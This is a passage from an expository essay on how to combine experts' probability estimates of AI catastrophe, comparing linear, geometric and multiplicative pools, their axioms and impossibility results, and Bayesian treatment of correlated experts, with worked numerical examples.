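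Supporters of the geometric pool complain that averaging probabilities wastes the information in very low reports. In their example, an outsider puts a risk at 10% and an insider with privileged information puts it at 0.1%. The linear pool gives 5.05% and the geometric pool gives 1.04%. If the insider had said 0.01%, cutting their odds tenfold, the linear pool would still give about 5.0%, but the geometric pool would fall to 0.33%.

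The example is persuasive partly because the insider gives the low number. With equal weights, neither rule uses that fact. Anyone who knows which expert is better informed should give that expert more weight under either rule.

If the sceptic on the AI panel lowers their estimate from 0.1% to 0.001%, the geometric pool falls from 3.6% to 0.8%, while the linear pool falls only from 18.37% to 18.33%. Dividing one member's odds by 100 divides the geometrically pooled odds by the cube root of 100, or about 4.6. A government that uses the geometric pool and considers a precaution worthwhile above a 1% risk would therefore take it under the sceptic's first estimate but not the second. Mennen argues that such differences should matter much less than disagreements at the high end, because anyone who cares whether an event's probability is 0.01% or far lower should be more concerned that the expert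 who says 1% might be right.

Very high reports have the same effect in the other direction. If Yampolskiy's estimate replaced the panel's 50%, the geometric pool would be 14.8%, 27.3% or 44.7%, depending on whether an analyst recorded his estimate as 99%, 99.9% or 99.99%. The linear pool would be about 35% in all three cases.

### Reports of exactly zero

The log-odds of 0% are minus infinity, so if any member with nonzero weight reports 0%, the geometric pool is 0%. Similarly, one report of 100% forces the pool to 100%. Andreessen's 0% would force the geometric pool of Grey and Segerie's whole list to 0%.

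If a panel contains both a 0% and a 100%, the formula divides zero by zero. Tammet and colleagues point out that the rule has no answer in this case, so a program that returns 50% is following its own convention. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which combines forecasts from language models, returns 0% whenever any report is 0% and none is 100%. It applies this convention to every rule it tests, even the plain average.

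*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses the term "veto effect" for the power of a zero report, and presents it as a way for each member of a group to block outcomes it detests. A veto makes sense when a group is choosing what to do, but it makes less sense in forecasting, because nobody can prevent a catastrophe by being certain that it won't happen.

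One person's zero should rule out a possibility for the whole group when it comes from observation. Pettigrew and Weisberg examine an argument by Baccelli and Stewart that relies on such zeros. In it, two people share a prior over the possible results of two coin tosses. One sees the first toss land heads, and the other sees the second land tails. Each gives 0% to the sequences they have ruled out, which leaves only heads followed by tails. The geometric pool correctly gives this sequence 100%. With the prior in Pettigrew and Weisberg's example, the linear pool gives it only a third, and gives the other two thirds to sequences that one of them knows did not happen.

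Pettigrew and Weisberg doubt that this supports the geometric pool in particular, because a rule based on the harmonic mean gives the same correct answer. They also point out that someone who reports a probability for every possible sequence has usually revealed what they saw, so it would be easier to ask them. Finally, if the two people start from different priors, the geometric pool blends the priors as well as the evidence, and someone may want a colleague's evidence without their starting assumptions. This problem is serious for AI risk, where much of the disagreement among experts is about starting assumptions.

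Nobody has ruled out an AI catastrophe by observation, the way someone who watches a series of coin tosses can rule out a particular sequence. A person who says 0% probably means a number too small to bother with. An analyst therefore has to change or discard reports of 0% before using the geometric pool, or switch to a rule that can handle them.

Flooring replaces every report below a chosen minimum with that minimum, and often caps high reports in the same way. If the panel's sceptic says 0%, the result depends heavily on the floor:

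| Floor | Geometric pool |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 0.01% | 1.7% |
| 0.001% | 0.8% |
| 0.0001% | 0.4% |

An analyst who sets a floor is in effect choosing the sceptic's probability. A 1% floor is justified only if nobody could have good reason to be more than 99% sure of avoiding catastrophe, which sceptics dispute. It would also replace a carefully considered answer of 0.1% with 1%. Flooring the pooled result instead, as Tammet and colleagues do in their simulations to keep scores finite, does not solve the problem, because a single report of 0% would still pull the pooled probability down to their floor of one in a million.

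Trimming discards the most extreme reports and averages the rest, on the assumption that extreme reports are mostly mistakes. Trimming can make the result more extreme. In an example from *Combining Forecasts (Part 1)*, teaching material for a forecasting class, it raises the average from 96.5% to 99%. On AI risk, the extreme reports may be the only ones from people who hold a particular threat model. Removing the highest and lowest reports from the panel of three leaves only the member who worries about misuse.

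The median uses the order of the reports but not the distances between them. The panel's median is 5% whether the sceptic says 0.1% or 0%. The median works well if most members are roughly right, but it is unstable when a panel splits into two camps. If five people say 0.1% and four say 50%, the median is 0.1%. If one person then switches from 0.1% to 50%, the median jumps to 50%, while the geometric pool only rises from 2.1% to 4.4%.

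### Strong evidence, or confidence in a model?

Whether very low reports deserve so much influence depends on where they come from. In Mennen's example of 20 coin tosses, geometric pooling combines the uninformed estimate of one in a million with the informed estimate of 10% to give 0.03%, which is far too low if the information behind the 10% is good.

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) describes an expert's log-odds as the total evidence the expert has, which is literally true only if the expert started at 50%. The person who says one in a million started at that probability, so their log-odds are strongly negative even though they have no evidence.

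Some replies to Mennen defended extreme probabilities. One commenter pointed out that such probabilities can be very reliable, as with the tiny probability that the Earth is hollow. Another ran a simulation in which the probability of an event starts at 50% and drifts as news arrives. Each expert reports the probability at a random moment. Experts who look later know everything the earlier ones knew, and their reports tend to be closer to 0% or 100%. Averaging log-odds gives these reports more influence, and it beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings. Mennen agreed that it did so for compelling reasons.

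However, the result depends on the starting point. If the probability had started at one in a million, a report of 10% would have been a sign of good information. Experts disagree about where to start for AI catastrophe. Someone who sees AI as one more general-purpose technology will start low and regard 50% as the extreme claim, while someone who sees it as the arrival of a more capable species may start much higher and regard 0.1% as extreme.

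The lottery and virus examples from the same discussion confirm that the reported probabilities alone cannot show whether the geometric pool is accurate. In both examples, the geometric pool of the ten reports is about one in 20 million. That is close enough for the lottery, where the nine low reports are right, but about two million times too low for the virus, where the single high report is right.

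We can judge a very low report by working out how sure the expert would have to be of their model. Suppose the risk would be 20% if a sceptic's model were wrong. Even if the model implies no risk, a sceptic who is 95% sure of it should report 1%. To report 0.001%, the sceptic would have to allow only a one in 20,000 chance that the model is wrong. An astronomer who has measured an asteroid's orbit precisely may have evidence that strong, but it is hard to see how anyone could have it about how institutions will handle AI systems that nobody has built yet. The same test applies to very high reports. An expert who gives a 1% chance to a rival model on which catastrophe is very unlikely cannot consistently report 99.9%.

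Very low probabilities are easier to defend when experts with rival models agree on them. Someone who expects humans to lose control of AI eventually may still think that extinction within the next month is extremely unlikely. A panel's low probabilities for next month could therefore rest on evidence that every member accepts, and averaging log-odds would be reasonable. For a deadline as distant as 2100, a very low probability probably reflects an expert's confidence in one model more than evidence the whole panel accepts. Geometric pooling then gives more influence to experts who make less allowance for their model being wrong.

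## Axioms and impossibility results

The arguments so far for the linear and geometric pools have started with where the experts' reports came from. Theorists also compare pooling rules by listing properties that a good rule should have, called axioms, and working out which rules have them. Dietrich and List recommend this method because people can judge axioms one at a time, which is easier than judging a complete formula. The method has not identified a single best rule, because several of the most attractive axioms conflict.

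Most of the theorems are about pooling whole sets of probabilities. An analyst divides the future into mutually exclusive possibilities, called worlds, and each expert gives every world a probability. An event is any collection of worlds. If the worlds are AI takeover, catastrophic misuse and neither, "catastrophe" is the event that contains takeover and misuse.

### The axioms and the rules that satisfy them

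Unanimity preservation means that if all the experts agree on the probability of every world, the pool assigns those probabilities. A stricter version applies to each event separately, so if every expert puts catastrophe at 20%, the pooled probability must also be 20%, even if they disagree about which kind of catastrophe to expect. The case for either version is that a summary of a panel's opinions should not contradict something the whole panel believes.

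Eventwise independence means that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the experts give to that event. A panel can therefore pool its probabilities for one event at a time, and whoever writes the questions cannot change an event's pooled probability by adding other events. In Dietrich and List's example, adding hail to a list of weather events cannot change the pooled probability of snow.

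External Bayesianity applies to evidence that every expert sees and interprets in the same way. Let $L(\omega)$ be the probability of the evidence in world $\omega$. Someone who learns the evidence updates by multiplying the probability of each world by $L(\omega)$ and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. The axiom requires the pooled probabilities to be the same whether the experts update before pooling or the analyst updates the pool afterwards. Otherwise, someone could influence the answer by choosing when to release the evidence. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, a corporate board is liable for an injury if, as a group, it thought the injury likely enough. If the order of updating and pooling mattered, the board might be liable under one order and not the other.

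Baccelli and Stewart (2020) point out in *Support for Geometric Pooling* that eventwise independence and external Bayesianity both require that the order of two operations not matter. The operations are pooling and removing events from the list for eventwise independence, and pooling and updating for external Bayesianity.

Preservation of probabilistic independence is a different axiom from eventwise independence, despite the similar name. Two events are probabilistically independent if learning that one happened would not change the probability of the other. The axiom requires that if every expert considers two events independent, they are also independent under the pooled probabilities. It seems odd for a group to treat an earthquake as a sign of a stock market crash when none of its members does.

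A fifth axiom, individualwise Bayesianity, requires the pooled probability to be the same whether one expert privately learns a piece of evidence before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards.

| Axiom | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative | One expert decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity about all worlds | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unanimity about a single event | Yes | No | No | Yes |
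| Eventwise independence | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| External Bayesianity | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Individualwise Bayesianity | No | No | Yes | No |
| Preservation of independence | No | No | No | Yes |

The table assumes many possible worlds and, except in the last column, at least two experts with some weight. The last column covers dictatorship, the theorists' term for a rule that always adopts one chosen expert's opinion. In *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) find that dictatorship satisfies ten of the twelve axioms they examine. They sensibly conclude that satisfying many axioms does not make a rule useful.

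Even unanimity is questionable when experts have private evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss Christensen's example of a doctor who is 97% confident about a drug dose and an equally qualified colleague who is 96% confident. It seems reasonable for the first doctor to become more confident, although any average of the two numbers is below 97%. Dietrich's *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information* (2004) shows that if two people with independent evidence each raise their probability from 10% to 50%, the right combined probability is 90%.

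### Why eventwise independence leads to averaging

Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that, when there are more than two worlds, linear pools are the only rules that satisfy both eventwise independence and unanimity preservation. The choice of formula is surprisingly limited because the pooled probabilities must always sum to 1, even though eventwise independence seems to allow any formula for each event.

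Take three worlds, A, B and C. Let $x$ be the list of the experts' probabilities for A and $y$ the list for B, which leaves $1-x-y$ for C. By eventwise independence, the pooled probability of A is some function $D_A(x)$, and likewise for the others, so:

$$D_A(x) + D_B(y) + D_C(1-x-y) = 1$$

The last term depends only on the sum $x+y$. If every expert moves all their probability for B over to A, that sum stays the same, and so the other two terms must have the same total as before:

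$$D_A(x) + D_B(y) = D_A(x+y) + D_B(0)$$

Unanimity preservation means that if every expert gives an event 0%, its pooled probability is also 0%, so $D_A(0) = 0$ and $D_B(0) = 0$. Setting $x$ to zero then shows that $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the same function, $D$, with $D(x+y) = D(x) + D(y)$. The only functions that satisfy this equation and stay between 0 and 1 are weighted sums of the experts' probabilities. The weights sum to 1 because $D$ must equal 1 when every expert says 100%.

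The proof also shows that an expert's weight must be the same for every event. This is inconvenient for AI risk, because a biosecurity specialist may know a lot about misuse and little about takeover. Suppose a machine learning researcher gives takeover 20%, misuse 0.2% and neither 79.8%, while a biosecurity specialist gives takeover 0.2%, misuse 20% and neither 79.8%. An analyst who gives each of them 90% of the weight in their own field gets 18.0% for takeover and 18.0% for misuse. The pooled probability of neither stays at 79.8% because both experts agree on it, so the three probabilities add up to 116%.

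The theorem does not apply to a bare yes/no question. With only two worlds, the formulas only need to give "yes" and "no" probabilities that sum to 1, and many rules do that. The geometric pool then satisfies both eventwise independence and unanimity. In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, Dietrich and List (2017) require more than four events. A yes/no question has exactly four, counting the certain event and the impossible one, and three worlds give eight.

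They also show that a version of the theorem still holds for a large class of lists that leave out artificial combinations such as "a blizzard or an interest-rate increase". Leaving the combined events out of a survey is therefore not a reliable way to avoid linear pooling.

### Takeover, misuse or neither

The machine learning researcher and the biosecurity specialist agree that the probability of catastrophe is 20.2%. (The example counts each catastrophe under whichever kind comes first.) They disagree almost completely about what would cause it. With equal weights, pooling over the three worlds gives:

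| | Takeover | Misuse | Neither | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researcher | 20% | 0.2% | 79.8% | 20.2% |
| Biosecurity specialist | 0.2% | 20% | 79.8% | 20.2% |
| Linear pool | 10.1% | 10.1% | 79.8% | 20.2% |
| Geometric pool | 2.4% | 2.4% | 95.2% | 4.8% |

The geometric mean of 20% and 0.2% is 2%, so takeover and misuse together get 4%, while "neither" keeps its 79.8%. Rescaling the three figures to sum to 100% raises the 4% to 4.8%. If the survey had asked only whether there would be a catastrophe, the geometric pool would have been 20.2%. Splitting "catastrophe" into takeover and misuse therefore cuts the pooled risk by three quarters, although both experts' views are unchanged. Splitting "neither" into scenarios that the experts dispute would raise the pooled risk again.

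The effect is much smaller when experts disagree less. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two people each give a 50% chance of no rain. One gives heavy rain a chance of one sixth and light rain one third, and the other reverses those figures. Geometric pooling over the three outcomes raises the probability of no rain to 51.5%. Experts with rival threat models are likely to disagree far more than this about particular scenarios.

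Dietrich and List's objection to eventwise independence can be used to defend the 4.8%. They object to applying it to combined events such as "snow or wind", because it ignores what the experts think about snow and about wind. Catastrophe is also a combined event, misuse or takeover. If the researcher has strong evidence against catastrophic misuse, and the specialist has strong evidence against takeover, then both mechanisms are unlikely and the total should be well below 20.2%. This is like the example of the monster under one of three beds, where each expert had looked under a different bed.

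But if the two low figures come from rival pictures of the world, exactly one of which is right, then the risk is 20.2% whether the researcher's picture or the specialist's is correct. A government that used the 4.8% would be wrong either way, so the geometric pool's failure to preserve unanimity about a single event is a serious fault here.

### Updating before or after pooling

Suppose one expert puts the risk at 1% and another at 50%, and then news arrives that both consider 80% likely if there will be a catastrophe and 20% likely if there won't. The news multiplies everyone's odds by 4. The linear pool of the original reports is 25.5%, and updating it gives:

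$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.255}{0.8 \times 0.255 + 0.2 \times 0.745} \approx 57.8\%$$

If the experts update first, the 1% becomes 3.9% and the 50% becomes 80%. With equal weights, their average is 41.9%. An official could therefore get a lower figure by releasing the news before the survey, or a higher one by holding it back until afterwards.

The geometric pool gives 28.7% in either order. Each expert's odds increase by a factor of 4, and the pool raises each factor to the power of that expert's weight. Since the weights sum to 1, the pooled odds also increase by a factor of exactly 4. With more than two worlds, the same argument works for the probability of each world:

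$$\prod_i \big(P_i(\omega)L(\omega)\big)^{w_i} = L(\omega)\prod_i P_i(\omega)^{w_i}$$

As *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) notes, this requires weights that sum to 1. The multiplicative pool in effect gives every expert a weight of 1, so it double-counts evidence that two experts share. With no correction for a prior, it combines the 1% and the 50% into 1%. Updating that 1% on the news gives 3.9%, but updating each expert's probability first and then multiplying the odds gives 13.9%.

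Elkin and Pettigrew nevertheless list multiplicative pools as satisfying external Bayesianity, because they consider only cases in which people learn for certain that some event in the survey has happened. Such evidence has a likelihood of 1 in the worlds where the event happens and 0 in the others. Counting it twice squares these likelihoods, which leaves them unchanged and so does no harm. Most evidence about AI only makes some outcomes more likely than others, so the stricter definition, which the multiplicative pool fails, is more relevant.

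When one expert learns something the others have not, the pool should count that evidence once. This requirement is called individualwise Bayesianity, and Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative pools satisfy it. Their proof begins with every expert giving all worlds the same probability, for which the rule returns some distribution $P_0$. One expert then learns evidence whose likelihoods are proportional to that expert's actual probabilities, $P_1$. By the axiom, the pool must become proportional to $P_0P_1$. Repeating this for each expert in turn gives $P_0P_1\cdots P_n$, which is the multiplicative pool. An analyst can use the factor $P_0$ to correct for a prior that the experts share.

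Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (1984) that the geometric pool is the only externally Bayesian rule under certain regularity conditions. Genest, McConway and Schervish then characterised the externally Bayesian rules in general in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (1986). Dietrich and List explain that the weights can change with the pattern of reports, as long as shared evidence does not change them. They consider the extra conditions that rule this out technical and not compelling in themselves, so they think geometric pooling still lacks a fully convincing set of axioms.

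For a bare p(doom), the axioms count against the linear pool but do not determine which alternative to use. On a yes/no question, the median of an odd number of reports is externally Bayesian, because shared evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor and so leaves the same expert in the middle. The median also satisfies unanimity preservation and, because there are only two worlds, eventwise independence. The geometric pool satisfies all three axioms too, yet for the invented panel of three, the median is 5% and the geometric pool is 3.6%.

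External Bayesianity also prevents only one kind of manipulation, so an expert can still move a geometric pool a long way by reporting an exaggerated number. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026) applies an impossibility result about programs that set prices for traders to the manipulability of externally Bayesian pooling.

### The conflict between the two axioms

The linear pool's failure in the updating example is not a peculiarity of the numbers. Suppose two experts have weights $w$ and $1-w$, and let $P_1(E)$ and $P_2(E)$ be the probabilities they gave to the evidence before seeing it. Pooling and then updating exceeds updating and then pooling by:

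$$\frac{w(1-w)\,\big(P_1(E)-P_2(E)\big)\big(P_1(C\mid E)-P_2(C\mid E)\big)}{w\,P_1(E)+(1-w)\,P_2(E)}$$

The order of pooling and updating makes no difference only if one expert has all the weight, both thought the evidence equally likely, or both give catastrophe the same probability after seeing it. Elkin and Pettigrew attribute this result to Madansky (1964). In the example, the sceptic gave the news a probability of 20.6% and the worried expert gave it 50%, so the order changes the answer by about 16 percentage points.

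With more than two worlds, eventwise independence and unanimity preservation require a linear pool, and a linear pool with fixed weights is externally Bayesian only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that it adopts one expert's probabilities and ignores the rest. No other rule can therefore satisfy all three axioms. Koliander and colleagues prove a version for continuous quantities that does not need unanimity preservation: any rule that satisfies eventwise independence and external Bayesianity is a dictatorship. So no non-dictatorial rule can have both the linear pool's advantage, that results don't depend on how a survey divides the outcomes, and the geometric pool's, that results don't depend on whether news arrives before or after pooling.

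Another of Elkin and Pettigrew's axioms, No Regrets, requires that no expert expect the group to lose money by buying or selling bets at the pooled price. No rule that returns a single number can satisfy it when experts disagree. Suppose a bet pays $1 if there is a catastrophe, and its price under the linear pool is 25.5 cents. The expert who says 1% expects the group to lose 24.5 cents if it buys the bet, and the expert who says 50% expects it to lose the same amount if it sells.

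### Events that every expert considers unrelated

Suppose two experts each consider an AI takeover and an engineered pandemic independent. One gives each event a probability of 10%, and therefore gives both together 1%. The other gives each event 50% and both together 25%. An equal-weight linear pool gives each event 30% and both together 13%, but independence would require 9%.

Koliander and colleagues show that if every expert's probabilities split into one factor for each component of a problem, geometric and multiplicative pools keep that structure, so the components remain independent. But these pools can fail to preserve independence between two events when the worlds being pooled contain further detail, such as which event came first. Suppose two experts both give takeover and pandemic 50% each and consider them independent, so that both together have a probability of 25%. They disagree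 about which would come first if both happened. One splits the 25% into 24% for takeover first and 1% for pandemic first, and the other does the reverse. The geometric pool then gives each event 41.0% and both together 11.6%, well below the 16.8% that independence would imply.

Dietrich and List describe the failure to preserve independence as very widespread. It affects every linear, geometric and multiplicative pool that is not a dictatorship. They doubt that the axiom of independence preservation is worth keeping in full, since some independence is accidental. They find it more plausible to preserve only the independence that comes from causal structure.

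Elkin and Pettigrew take the failure more seriously. They cite an argument by Kyburg and Pittarelli that a group that breaks the axiom will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. However, a linear pool is itself a consistent set of probabilities, so no set of bets at the pooled prices can guarantee a loss. The group would face a certain loss only if it used the pooled prices for some bets and treated the events as independent for others.

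When the experts have rival models, the pool should link the two events. In the 10% and 50% example, a pandemic is five times as likely on the worried expert's model. If one happens, the probability that this model is right rises from one half to five sixths. The probability of takeover then rises from 30% to:

$$\tfrac{1}{6}\times 10\% + \tfrac{5}{6}\times 50\% \approx 43.3\%$$

The linear pool already implies this figure, since 13% divided by 30% is also 43.3%. Both experts believe a pandemic would not make a takeover more likely, and they may be right about the causes. Someone who doesn't know which expert to believe should still worry more about takeover after a pandemic, because the pandemic is evidence about which expert is right.

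### Are fixed weights the real fault?

The same reasoning explains the updating example. If each weight is the probability that a model is right, as *Average probabilities, not log odds* assumes in defending averaging, the weights should change when evidence arrives. The problem in the example would then come from keeping them fixed, not from averaging.

The calculation supports this. By Bayes' theorem, each new weight is proportional to the old weight multiplied by the probability the model gave to the evidence:

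$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,P_i(E)}{\sum_j w_j\,P_j(E)}$$

The sceptic gave the news a probability of 20.6% and the worried expert gave it 50%, so equal weights become 29.2% and 70.8%. Averaging the updated reports with these weights gives 0.292 × 3.9% + 0.708 × 80%, which is 57.8%. Pooling first and updating afterwards gives the same result. Elkin and Pettigrew credit Raiffa (1968) with the theorem that this reweighting always makes the two orders agree.

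They illustrate it with two equally expert racegoers, Daniel and Fang. Daniel thought it very likely that a horse called Sugar had won yesterday's race, and Fang thought it very unlikely. When the newspaper reports that Sugar won, it seems natural to trust Daniel more about today's race. But a linear pool that satisfies external Bayesianity would have to keep the same weights on their opinions.

In *A theory of Bayesian groups*, Dietrich judges averaging much more harshly, calling its failure to update by Bayes' rule a "death penalty". He assumes that a fixed rule determines a group's beliefs at any moment from its members' beliefs at that moment alone. Reweighting breaks this assumption, because the new weights also depend on what each expert expected before the news. His objection stands if the group is supposed to be an agent with no memory beyond its members' current opinions, but a government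 advised by experts can keep records of their earlier opinions.

The records are essential, though, because an analyst who sees only the updated reports of 3.9% and 80% cannot tell how the weights should have changed. Experts would have to say in advance how likely they think various developments are, since it is easy to claim afterwards to have expected the news. Few published estimates of p(doom) include such forecasts.

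Rival models also weaken the case for external Bayesianity, because the axiom covers only evidence that everyone interprets in the same way. Suppose a loss-of-control expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and an expert with the normal-technology view puts it at 1%. The first expert thinks a breakthrough in AI capability is 80% likely if there will be a catastrophe and 20% likely otherwise. The second considers it 30% likely either way, so a breakthrough would not change that expert's estimate. External Bayesianity doesn't apply here because the experts interpret the breakthrough differently. Reweighting still works, because it uses each model's own prediction. If the breakthrough happens, the weights move from 50% each to 62.5% for loss of control and 37.5% for normal technology, and the pooled risk becomes 50.4%. If the normal-technology expert had given the breakthrough a 50% chance,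 as the loss-of-control expert did overall, the weights would not have changed and the pooled risk would have been 40.5%.

Some of the linear pool's faults would remain even if its weights could change. When two experts with independent evidence both move from 10% to 25%, the correct combined probability is 50%, but any weighted average of their estimates is 25%. Reweighting is the correct fix when the experts disagree about which model is right.

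### Which axioms matter for rival threat models

Dietrich and List think that linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of using evidence. They recommend geometric pooling for experts who share all their information and multiplicative pooling for experts whose information is private. Neither case covers experts who reason from incompatible models, exactly one of which is right, and this is the case that justifies linear pooling. Tammet and colleagues point out that axioms describe a rule's formal properties but do not determine whether the rule is correct for a given set of reports.

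When experts hold rival models, a pooling rule must satisfy two axioms. First, it must preserve unanimity about single events, because if every model implies the same risk of catastrophe, that is the risk whichever model is right. Second, the pooled risk must not depend on how finely a survey divides catastrophes, because the probability of catastrophe within each model doesn't. External Bayesianity remains a reasonable requirement if the weights can change with the evidence. Preserving independence is undesirable, as the pandemic example illustrates.

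The axioms about evidence matter more among experts who share a threat model. An analyst can combine those experts' reports first and then average across models. This two-step method violates eventwise independence if the rule for combining reports within each model does, as the geometric and multiplicative pools do, so it is important for the analyst to decide how to divide the outcomes before seeing anyone's numbers.

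## Supra-Bayesian updating: treating expert reports as evidence

Supra-Bayesian updating starts from why an expert would say 1% or 50%, which the axioms for comparing pooling rules don't address. The analyst treats the experts' reports as data, much as a doctor treats test results, and uses Bayes' theorem to update their own probability of catastrophe. Baccelli and Stewart describe this as the gold standard for learning from other people's opinions. Different assumptions about the experts can make it yield the multiplicative, geometric or linear pool.

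### The procedure

Before seeing any reports, the analyst chooses a prior probability of catastrophe, $P(C)$. The analyst then works out how likely this exact set of reports $q_1, \dots, q_n$ would be if there will be a catastrophe, and how likely it would be if there won't. Bayes' theorem combines the three numbers:

$$\frac{P(C\mid q_1,\dots,q_n)}{P(\neg C\mid q_1,\dots,q_n)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)}\times\frac{P(q_1,\dots,q_n\mid C)}{P(q_1,\dots,q_n\mid \neg C)}$$

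The likelihoods have to cover the whole set of reports at once, because one report can change what another one means. In an example from Toby Ord, players A, B and C each get one of three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. A and B each look at their own card and privately report a 50% probability that C will win. A player holding the king would have said 0%, so C must have it and is certain to win.

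The procedure gives the right answer here. The prior probability that C has the king is one third. If C has it, A and B are certain to say 50% each. If C doesn't, one of them has it and says 0%, so they can't both say 50%. Two reports of 50% therefore give a posterior of 100%. The linear pool, the geometric pool and the median all give 50%. An analyst who multiplied the separate likelihoods of the two reports would get 67%, because each report alone is only twice as likely if C has the king as if C doesn't.

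### When log-odds follow a normal distribution

Experts can report any probability, so the analyst needs a compact way to describe the likelihoods. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) builds on earlier models by French and Lindley in which the experts' log-odds follow a normal distribution. The vector of reported log-odds, $\ell$, has mean $m_1$ if the event will happen and $m_0$ if it won't. In both cases its covariance matrix is $S$, which records how much each expert's reports vary and how strongly they vary with the other experts' reports.

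The log of the likelihood ratio is the difference between two quadratic expressions in $\ell$. Because $S$ is the same in both, the squared terms cancel and a weighted sum remains:

$$\text{posterior log-odds} = \text{prior log-odds} + w^{T}\left(\ell - \frac{m_1+m_0}{2}\right), \qquad w = S^{-1}(m_1 - m_0)$$

With a single expert, the weight corrects for over- or underconfidence. Suppose a weather forecaster's log-odds for rain average 1 before wet days and −1 before dry days. If the variance around each average is 2, the weight is 2/2, or 1, and the analyst should take the forecasts at face value. If the variance is 4, the forecaster is overconfident and the weight is only 1/2. An analyst with a prior of 50% should then respond to a forecast of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) by moving to 75% (odds of 3 to 1).

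With several experts, the weights also depend on what they have in common.

### Independent evidence: the multiplicative pool

The simplest case has three assumptions, which Tammet and colleagues set out: the reports are calibrated, the experts started from the same prior, and their evidence is independent once the outcome is fixed. Every weight is then 1. If $o_0$ is the prior odds and $o_i$ is expert $i$'s odds, the posterior odds are:

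$$o_0\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{o_i}{o_0}$$

This is the multiplicative pool, corrected for the shared prior. Each ratio $o_i/o_0$ is the strength of one expert's evidence. With a prior of 50%, $o_0$ is 1 and the rule multiplies the experts' odds.

For the panel of three, who say 0.1%, 5% and 50%, the product of the odds is 1/18,981. With a prior of 50%, the pooled probability is about 0.005%, far below the geometric pool's 3.6%. It rises to 1.9% with a prior of 5%, 34.1% with a prior of 1%, and 98.1% with a prior of 0.1%.

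If the experts' reports stay fixed, a lower prior leads to a higher combined probability, because each expert must have seen stronger evidence of catastrophe to arrive at the same report. A report of 50% implies no net evidence if the expert started at 50%, but evidence favouring catastrophe by 999 to 1 if the expert started at 0.1%. With three experts, the formula divides by the prior odds three times and multiplies by them once, so cutting the prior odds tenfold raises the posterior odds a hundredfold.

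The prior here represents both the analyst's starting probability and the experts', but the two can differ. If the experts all started at 5%, their combined evidence multiplies the odds by 0.36, so an analyst who started at 0.1% should end at about 0.04%. The same analyst would reach 98.1% from the same reports by assuming that the experts had also started at 0.1%.

So the analyst needs to know the probabilities the experts started from, which published estimates don't include. *Combining expert probabilities using the product of odds* identifies the missing number as the probability of the event given only the information that the analyst and the expert share. It suggests putting a probability distribution over this number when it is unknown. For AI risk, the shared information would include most of the public literature, but experts with rival threat models would draw different probabilities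 from it, so there may be no shared starting probability to estimate.

### How much correlated experts add

AI researchers who rely on the same papers and arguments will tend to give estimates that are too high or too low together. Suppose all $n$ experts are equally accurate and calibrated, and every pair has the same correlation $r$ once the outcome is fixed. Kahn shows that each expert's weight is then:

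$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+(n-1)r}$$

The weights add up to $n/(1+(n-1)r)$, which is the number of independent experts who would provide as much information. If $r$ is 0.5, 1,000 experts count as about two. As the panel grows, the number approaches $1/r$, so a panel with a correlation of 0.1 can never provide more information than ten independent experts. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise found that the upper limits for dependent sources tend to be "remarkably low".

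Correlation also reduces the influence of the prior, as the results for the panel of three show:

| Correlation | Prior 50% | Prior 5% | Prior 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005% | 1.9% | 34.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 6.7% |
| Close to 1 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% |

The top row is the multiplicative pool and the bottom row is the geometric pool. As the correlation approaches 1, the experts' weights approach one third each, and the prior drops out. But experts whose reports were almost perfectly correlated would rarely disagree as much as this panel does. Anyone who defends the geometric pool by saying the experts share nearly all their evidence has to explain why one says 0.1% and another 50%.

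In Kahn's simulations with up to ten experts, the multiplicative pool matched the full normal model when the reports were independent, but its scores fell steeply as their correlation and the number of experts increased. Linear pools did poorly at low correlations but caught up at a correlation of 0.5.

Real panels contain groups, which $S$ can describe. Suppose the nine experts who share a model say 1% and the tenth says 50%. With a prior of 5% and ten independent reports, the posterior would be about one in 2.8 million. But if the nine have a correlation of 0.9 with one another and none with the tenth, together they count as 1.1 experts, and the posterior is 14%. If someone can estimate the correlations, this is a more principled way to handle head counts than choosing between equal weights per expert and equal weights per model.

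Those estimates matter a great deal because the formula can give an expert a negative weight. Suppose two experts' log-odds each have a variance of 2, with a covariance of 1.8. The first expert's average log-odds differ by 2 between the two outcomes, and the second's differ by 1. Their weights are then 2.9 and −2.1. The second report is useful mainly as a measure of the error that both experts share, so the analyst subtracts it. As a result, the combined risk estimate rises when the second expert becomes less worried, which few ministers would accept.

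Dependence can also make reports more informative, as in the card game. If C doesn't have the king, exactly one of A and B does, so their reports always differ. Two experts with a correlation of −0.5 would count as four independent ones, and that number grows without limit as the correlation approaches −1.

### 241 language models that say 10%

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) provides an extreme example of agreement without independence. Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

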